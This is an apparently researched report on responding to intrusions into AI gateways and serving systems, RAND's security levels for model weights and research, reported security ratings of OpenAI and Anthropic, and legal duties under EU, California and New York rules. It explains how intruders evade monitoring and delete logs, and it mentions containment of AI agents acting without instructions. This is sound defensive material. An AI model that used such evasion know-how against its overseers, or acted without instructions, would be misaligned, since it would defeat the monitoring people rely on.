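The period over which a company combines signals also matters. At RAGFlow, the suspicious web request came several days before the intruders ran any code, so a rule that required both on the same day would have missed the connection. Matching signals over a week would have caught it, but in the example this produces about 46 false alerts a week, compared with seven for same-day matching.

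Several signals can also fail at once, because an intruder who switches off a machine's monitoring software stops every signal that depends on it. IC3's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory by several government agencies, recommends combining a device's own logs with separate records of administrators' commands, container activity and network traffic. The advisory is about routers and similar equipment, but any machine's own logs become unreliable once an intruder controls the machine.

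Microsoft, which sells the monitoring product that runs these searches, says one of them produces few false alarms but gives no measured rate. A company would need to measure the rate on its own servers before deciding how many alerts its staff can handle.

### Log retention

Once staff have confirmed an intrusion, they need to know how it began and what the intruder reached. Suppose it has lasted 400 days, about as long as the average BRICKSTORM case, and the company keeps its logs for 90 days. The logs from the first 310 days, including the entry, are gone, so the company may be unable to find the flaw that let the intruder in or tell which credentials they read. The safest course is to treat every credential the server held during those 400 days as stolen.

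Evidence can keep disappearing after a company discovers an intrusion. If the company discovers it on day 60 of the intrusion, its 90-day logs still cover everything. If it then investigates for 40 days without switching off automatic deletion, it loses the logs from the first ten days, which are probably the ones it needs most. Suspending deletion should be among the first things it does.

Mandiant recommends keeping logs in central storage for well over 90 days. Even a year of logs would miss the start of the 400-day intrusion, so a company worried about spies like those behind BRICKSTORM should probably keep two years or more.

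Keeping everything that long would create a new risk at an AI company, because logs can contain prompts and answers that a later intruder could steal. The company can instead keep records of activity for longer than the text of conversations. The investigation mostly needs the records that Google Cloud describes, which show who did what, where and when for each administrative action and each access to data. These take up far less space than full conversations and reveal less about users. If the company deletes the text of conversations after 30 days, it may still be able to tell which accounts the intruder looked at, though not exactly what the intruder read.

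Logs also have to be protected from the intruder. NIST advises companies to copy them constantly to a small number of log servers, so that deleting the originals doesn't destroy the evidence. Google Cloud recommends requiring a second person's approval to clear logs. But according to IC3, the intruders in its advisory sometimes stopped devices from sending logs to central servers, so an alert should also go off when a machine suddenly stops sending them.

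### Removing the intruder, in order

The trade publication MeriTalk quotes Jermaine Roebuck, CISA's associate director for threat hunting, as saying that organisations struggle to choose the right steps against advanced intruders and to put them in the right order. CISA released a free tool to help (*Eviction Strategies Tool Released*, 2025). It matches an intruder's known methods to countermeasures and assembles them into a plan.

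Investigators should first establish which systems the intruder has reached. NIST tells them to search other likely targets as well as the machines they know are compromised, because an intrusion they overlook could continue indefinitely. At an AI gateway, this means checking every system that the gateway's credentials can open. They also need to keep the investigation secret. IC3 warns that intruders may break into mail servers or administrators' accounts to watch for signs of discovery, so planning the removal over the company's ordinary email could reveal the plan to the intruder.

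The company then cuts off all of the intruder's access at once. Suppose an intruder has a login key and a hidden program. If staff remove the login key on Monday and the program on Wednesday, the intruder has two days to notice and create another way in. IC3 says that simultaneous action "may be necessary" for complete and lasting removal, and that partial action can alert the intruder.

Serving systems in the cloud often replace a stopped machine automatically so that customers don't notice a failure. The replacement may have the same flaw and the same keys. Google Cloud warns that these automatic controls can undo containment and let the intruder back in, so staff have to change them before they shut a machine down.

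The next step is to replace every credential the intruder could have read. Issuing a new key doesn't necessarily cancel the old one, as LiteLLM's unrevoked master key showed, and changing a password may not end open sessions. CISA lists replacing an application's secrets and revoking Microsoft 365 login tokens as two separate countermeasures. The company can cancel old keys when it cuts off access, but should enter the new ones only on clean machines.

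The fourth step is to rebuild those machines from sources the company has verified. NIST advises checking backups for signs of the intrusion before restoring them. After a 400-day intrusion, every backup made during it is suspect, and a company that keeps only 90 days of backups has none from before the break-in. That company would have to reinstall the software from the original suppliers and copy over only the data it needs. Before reconnecting anything, any company also has to repair the flaw that let the intruder in, which is difficult if the logs showing how the intruder got in are gone.

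NIST adds that after an intrusion by a highly sophisticated group whose methods remain partly unknown, a company may have to replace its hardware. Replacing a cluster of AI accelerators could be extremely expensive. A company that rents its machines can move to others, but it has to rely on the cloud provider to check the old ones.

Before the rebuilt service handles real traffic, staff should compare its weights and settings with known-good fingerprints. These need to have been recorded before the intrusion and stored where the intruder couldn't change them, or published by the model's developer. The check is quick, since reading a terabyte of weights at 2 gigabytes per second takes a little over eight minutes. The settings compared should include prompt templates, adapters and the list of addresses the gateway sends requests to. IC3 recommends checking the software in a network device's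 memory as well as the copy on its disk, because the two can differ.

Fingerprints don't work for material that changes every day, such as an agent's memory or a store of company documents, because it has no single correct version. Staff have to review the changes made during the intrusion or restore an older copy and lose recent work.

Finally, the company keeps watching for signs of the intruder, especially attempts to log in with cancelled keys, which show that someone still has copies. The BRICKSTORM intruders once installed a program that stayed inactive for months, so a month without suspicious activity doesn't prove that the intruder has gone.

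### A clean gateway with stolen keys

Suppose an insurance company discovers that an intruder has controlled its AI gateway for 60 days. Staff delete the machine, install a repaired version from the official source and change the administrators' passwords. They copy the old settings across, including the keys for two model providers, because changing those keys might interrupt the company's applications.

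The new server's settings contain the same two keys that the intruder copied weeks ago. The server still passes every check because it contains no malware, its software is genuine and its settings match the approved version, which includes those keys.

The intruder can now send requests to the providers from another computer. Those requests never pass through the gateway, so none of the signals on the gateway can reveal them. To the providers, they look like the insurer's requests, and the insurer pays for them. Depending on the keys' permissions, the intruder may also be able to open files the insurer has stored with a provider.

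The insurer could still find the theft by comparing the number of requests the gateway forwards with the number the providers bill for. If the gateway's records show 200,000 requests a day and the providers bill for 208,000, the gateway didn't send the other 8,000. On a monthly bill alone, that extra 4% might look like ordinary growth. The comparison works only if the insurer uses these keys nowhere else and both sides count failed and repeated requests the same way.

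To shut the intruder out, the insurer has to create new provider keys, put them on the clean gateway and cancel the old ones. It should then send a test request with each old key and confirm that the provider refuses it.

The insurer also has to replace the gateway's master key, its database password and the teams' substitute keys. If the insurer had kept the old master key as well, the intruder might have been able to log in to the new gateway as an administrator. Each kind of credential has to be changed in a different place, and if 40 teams have their own substitute keys, all 40 have to update their applications. This may be why a company in a hurry would rebuild the server and leave the keys for later.

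### Shutting down at once or watching first

Finding out how far an intruder has got takes time, and the intruder remains inside while investigators work. NIST tells organisations to balance the need to recover quickly against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly, but it doesn't set a general rule for how long to wait.

The case for waiting is strongest when a spy has several ways in. If the company shuts down the one compromised machine it knows about, the spy may hide more carefully on the others. IC3 says that a response on one network can also prompt the same group to hide its access on other victims' networks. Shutting a machine down too quickly can also destroy evidence, because anything held only in memory disappears when it loses power.

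But NIST warns that deliberate delay can be dangerous, because the attacker may gain more privileges or break into other systems. It advises incident teams to consult their lawyers before diverting an attacker into a closed environment for observation. The company may also have to explain to customers why it let someone read their conversations after it knew about the intrusion.

Some attackers move too fast for observation to be practical. Criminals who break into networks often pass their access to a second group, and Mandiant found that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. No employee can read an alert and respond in 22 seconds, so a company facing such attackers needs some automatic containment. CISA's December 2026 guidance also calls for faster containment, according to Eddy's *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic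 AI intrusions* (2026). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) lists collecting evidence and shutting down the activity as parts of the same response stage when AI agents act without instructions during training or testing.

How long staff watch an intruder before cutting off access should depend mainly on what the intruder can still gain. If a spy has been reading prompts for 300 days, another five days adds less than 2% to the reading time, though those days could include an unusually sensitive conversation. A thief copying a terabyte of weights at 10 megabits per second needs about nine days. If the company discovers the theft on day five, watching for another five days would let the thief finish, so staff should stop the transfer immediately, even if they don't yet know how the thief got in.

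A company can sometimes disconnect a machine from the network without switching it off. This stops the theft and preserves the memory for investigators, although the intruder can still tell that someone has noticed. Google Cloud suggests isolating test machines automatically but requiring a person's approval for machines that serve customers, because shutting those down can do as much damage as the attack.

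Preparation makes the choice easier by shortening the investigation. Google Cloud estimates that a team with the right permissions already in place can copy a cloud server's disk in about 10 to 30 minutes. Without them, the copy may take hours or days.

Google tested its preparations on a real intrusion. Someone had submitted a malicious job through an exposed interface on a test machine running Ray. An alert for cryptocurrency mining went off, and automated tools copied the disk, identified the miner and flagged unsafe firewall rules. After engineers confirmed the cause, the tools isolated the machine. The investigation and containment took less than 60 minutes, although the team had never investigated Ray before. Google says such work would previously have taken days.

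This is a single case that Google reported about its own system, and the 60 minutes don't include any time the intruder spent on the machine before the alert. Miners are also easier to find than spies, so the case is weak evidence of how quickly the same system would notice someone who only read prompts.

A company may reasonably choose to watch intruders like that for a few days before acting. It should set a deadline in advance and decide what would make it act sooner, such as a large outgoing transfer or a login to the systems that store the weights. NIST recommends that an organisation's response policy state who has the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment. Otherwise, the company could spend the first hours of its response working out who can make that decision.

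## How well AI developers are protected against state attackers

How well these defences work depends on who is attacking. A rule that two people must approve access may stop a criminal with one stolen password, but not an intelligence agency that has recruited both employees. RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, sorts attackers into five classes by skills and resources, lists 38 ways attackers could get a model's weights, and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each class.

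The 38 routes fall into nine categories. Four are familiar kinds of hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing genuine credentials, breaking the login system, and bypassing it, for example through a less secure copy of the weights. The other five are attacks specific to AI; eavesdropping and attacks on isolated networks; physical break-ins; compromised suppliers; and human intelligence, such as bribing an employee or getting a spy hired. Physical and human routes make up 12 of the 38, so a developer that fixed every software flaw could still have its weights stolen.

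Each level adds measures to those of the levels below it.

| Level | What it should usually withstand | Examples of attackers | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | Two-factor login, access logs, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Moderate or untargeted efforts by professionals | Professional hackers working alone, capable groups on low-priority jobs | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
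| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Restricted software for working with the weights, a programme against insider threats, decoys |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The few operations such a state considers most important | A completely isolated network, strict limits on suppliers |

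SL4 and SL5 involve the same states but differ in how much priority the state gives the operation. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than a hundred SL4 operations a year, but they give top priority to only a handful. A laboratory therefore has to judge how much a government wants its model as well as how skilled that government's hackers are.

RAND also calls for independent layers of security (two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5) because state hackers may know of flaws that nobody else has found. If an attacker has an even chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 25% with two layers, about 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. These odds hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's account can switch off all eight, they may protect the weights little better than a single layer would.

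In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It wrote that off-the-shelf products and standard practices couldn't defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

The levels measure only how well a developer protects its weights from theft. RAND left out tampering with models and the theft of training data and source code. A developer's level therefore doesn't directly show whether a spy could read its customers' conversations, although many of the same measures would help protect them.

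### The basis for RAND's estimates

In an example from RAND (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance.

These percentages are based on expert judgement rather than a count of real attacks. RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 according to the report's conclusion), including 14 staff members of leading AI companies. The experts rated how feasible each route was for each class of attacker on a scale from 1 to 5, and some later discussed the ratings in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the routes. The published scores are a rough summary of their views, not a mathematical average.

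For the 80% figure, RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with only SL1 protection, which is much weaker than a leading developer should have. It counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. The figure is therefore not a state's chance of stealing a leading model. The example also comes from the AI-specific category, where most experts agreed their estimates were very uncertain.

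However, the percentages are for a single operation. If twenty amateurs each had an independent 10% chance of success, there would be about an 88% chance that at least one succeeded.

RAND scored feasibility as it was in 2024 and warned that some scores might change substantially. Attackers now have better tools. Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) describes Artex, an AI-powered program that can automate attacks on many organisations in quick succession. US officials suspect that hackers tied to China used it to break into several government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. Beijing denies such allegations. The suspected attacks used AI rather than targeting it, but attackers could use the same tool against an AI developer.

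RAND gives several reasons why its scores might be too low. States develop methods that outsiders discover only years later, and national-security experts told RAND that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The price of developing an attack also poorly predicts whether a state would use it, because the state can reuse the same method against many targets.

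RAND's claim that most advanced intruders "persist for years before discovery" is less well supported. RAND cites a study of how long unknown software flaws survive, not how long an intruder stays inside one victim. Mandiant reports a median of 122 days before discovery for espionage intrusions, though that figure excludes undiscovered intrusions.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. If that is right, the two companies can probably keep out most criminals but can't count on stopping a state. The newspaper cited security reviews and two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters, in an account carried by Daily Sabah, said it couldn't independently verify the story.

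Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has examined how the two companies handle security, gave a similar assessment under her own name. She told the Financial Times that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Her statement makes the report more credible, but her assessment may rest partly on the same reviews.

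Anthropic said that RAND made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems. It added that it limits what it publishes about its security so that attackers can't exploit the information. RAND did not respond to Reuters' questions.

If RAND had no access, the rating is less certain, because outsiders can't see many of the measures that SL3 requires, such as decoys or limits on who can work with the weights. They can't see hidden weaknesses either, so the rating could be too low or too high. The rating also doesn't show how far short a company falls. Each level includes a long list of measures, so a company "just below" SL3 could lack one measure or several. RAND says that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that a company may reach the same goals in other ways.

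On the same day, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to AI developers' internal systems so they could assess models' capabilities and safety measures. If the evaluators also examined security, they could settle much of the disagreement over security ratings made without inside access, but their login accounts would give intruders another way in.

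OpenAI didn't immediately respond to Reuters. According to newmoney's Greek summary of the *Financial Times* story, OpenAI told the newspaper that protecting its weights was among its highest priorities and that it used several layers of defence, including its own most advanced AI systems. In that reply, OpenAI didn't give a security level or dispute the one reported.

The best evidence about Anthropic comes from the company itself. Its August 2026 risk report covers February to July (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged its security not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. The company described sophisticated insiders as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, along with state hackers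 who combine several zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) into one attack.

A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses, so this admission is more convincing than an anonymous rating. It also fits the reported level, since RAND expects SL3 to stop disgruntled employees and other insiders, and a company that can't stop sophisticated insiders may fall slightly short of it. But a single rating can obscure a company's particular strengths and weaknesses. In 2025, Anthropic said its controls were meant to stop state hackers who attack many organisations at once, which would cover some of what SL4 is for.

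Anthropic also wrote that no leading developer was secure enough against such attackers. That claim is weaker evidence, because Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' systems as it can its own, and because the claim makes Anthropic's shortcomings look normal.

None of this shows that anyone has stolen a model. As newmoney points out, the reviews assessed how well the companies could resist an attack and didn't find that one had succeeded. But the rating makes the lack of known thefts less reassuring, because a developer that can't reliably keep a state out may not reliably detect an intrusion.

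### Protecting research as well as weights

A developer could protect its weights perfectly and still lose the ideas behind its next model. RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers how to protect the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. It cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, someone who stole two years of progress could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing.

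A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but not its research ideas, which are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. An employee can reveal an idea in a conversation or a conference talk, which limits on outgoing data can't prevent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts who considered human intelligence threats highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

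The report lists 44 routes and defines five more levels, called insight security levels. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up people, information and systems so that few individuals know the whole of a valuable method. The intruder who took details of OpenAI's technology from an employee forum in 2023 might have learned much less if each research group had used its own forum, though OpenAI's researchers would also have learned less from one another.

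For that reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for research than for weights. Their fourth and fifth levels may involve government-standard vetting, separate facilities shielded against electronic eavesdropping, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. They don't argue that every idea needs this much protection. A company that thinks its weights are the likelier target might reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and only the second level for its research.

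A thief who has the weights may be able to work out some of the techniques behind them, so the RAND team treats the insight levels as additions to the protection of weights.

A short document can matter as much as a model. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although it said in a joint statement with other US officials that the risk wasn't immediate or widespread. Nobody has published the discoveries, but if a spy could reproduce one from a few pages of notes, they wouldn't need to steal the model that helped find it.

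### The cost of going higher

Rosen said that better protection would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting employees' access, and that these steps could slow the development of AI models. RAND's experts had argued about the same drawbacks in 2024. They disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

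If the second group is right, a developer could give up a great deal of productivity without keeping out the states it most fears. That is a reason not to expect SL5 to work perfectly, but it is a weaker argument against SL4, because most state operations aren't top priority. The security measures might also slow down an attacker who eventually gets in, which gives the developer more chances to notice.

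The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said that weights couldn't be secure unless a company cut the number drastically, perhaps to a few tens of people. Others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. As a partial solution, RAND suggests letting researchers work with a model through software that prevents them from copying it, so that a company could restrict direct access to the weights while allowing more people to do research with them.

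RAND reports "heated debate" among experts over limits on outgoing data. Some thought the limits extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate users. The earlier arithmetic suggests that either view can be right, depending on the size of the model.

Some improvements are less demanding, however. In May 2024 RAND listed seven measures that it said companies could achieve within a year but had not widely implemented. They included keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and hiring outsiders to test the defences with simulated attacks. The list also included confidential computing, which nearly all the experts supported but which wasn't yet ready for commercial services. More than two years later, the reported ratings suggest that the two companies have at best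 met the standard for stopping criminals and insiders.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, told the Financial Times that AI developers could do much more and "should frankly be required to", according to Gupta. She also saw a gap between the risks the companies describe in public and what they spend on preventing them.

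Competition is the strongest argument for a requirement. The leading model has typically held first place for only about seven weeks, so a company that lost a month by isolating its researchers might lose its lead. If every developer had to accept the same delay, none would lose ground to the others by being careful. But a national requirement wouldn't slow foreign competitors, and a badly written one could make companies spend money on the wrong measures. RAND warns that an overly prescriptive framework can distract a security team from its organisation's own needs.

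Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had invested heavily in protecting its models, and that protecting the strongest ones from states was a national-security matter that required continuing cooperation between companies and governments. Rosen agrees that companies need more government support, including classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. RAND also concluded that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national-security community.

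Shared responsibility is reasonable, because a private company can't be expected to know everything an intelligence agency knows about foreign hackers. But it doesn't excuse a company from measures it could take alone, such as reducing the number of people with access to the weights, which doesn't require classified information.

It is also unclear how much the US government could help. The reported break-ins at its own agencies show that access to secret intelligence doesn't guarantee good defences. Khaleej Times reports that job cuts have depleted CISA, the agency most directly responsible for helping companies defend themselves, and that it has had no Senate-confirmed leader for nearly two years. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, called on the administration to rebuild CISA.

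### What the law requires

Developers already have some legal duties, but these don't amount to the requirement Neuberger wants. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" (in practice, the most capable ones) to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The Act doesn't define "adequate" by RAND's levels or any other scale.

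The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, is more specific. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, which are roughly the attackers that SL3 covers. They must also include any other attackers they expect, which for a leading developer should mean states, but the code doesn't specify how strong the protection against them must be.

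California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the choice of security measures to the developer. Companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or copying. A company that promised only modest protection could therefore comply with the law and still be an easy target for state attackers.

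The reporting duties differ more. Under the EU code, a developer has five days after learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including the theft of weights, to send a first report to the EU's AI Office. California generally allows 15 days for what it calls a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for the incidents it covers.

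California counts unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, which excludes the kind of theft a spy would be most likely to attempt. If a government secretly copied a model and used it only to analyse documents, a developer that discovered the theft would have to report it within five days under the EU code, but might never have to report it in California. Neither set of rules would require the developer to tell the public.
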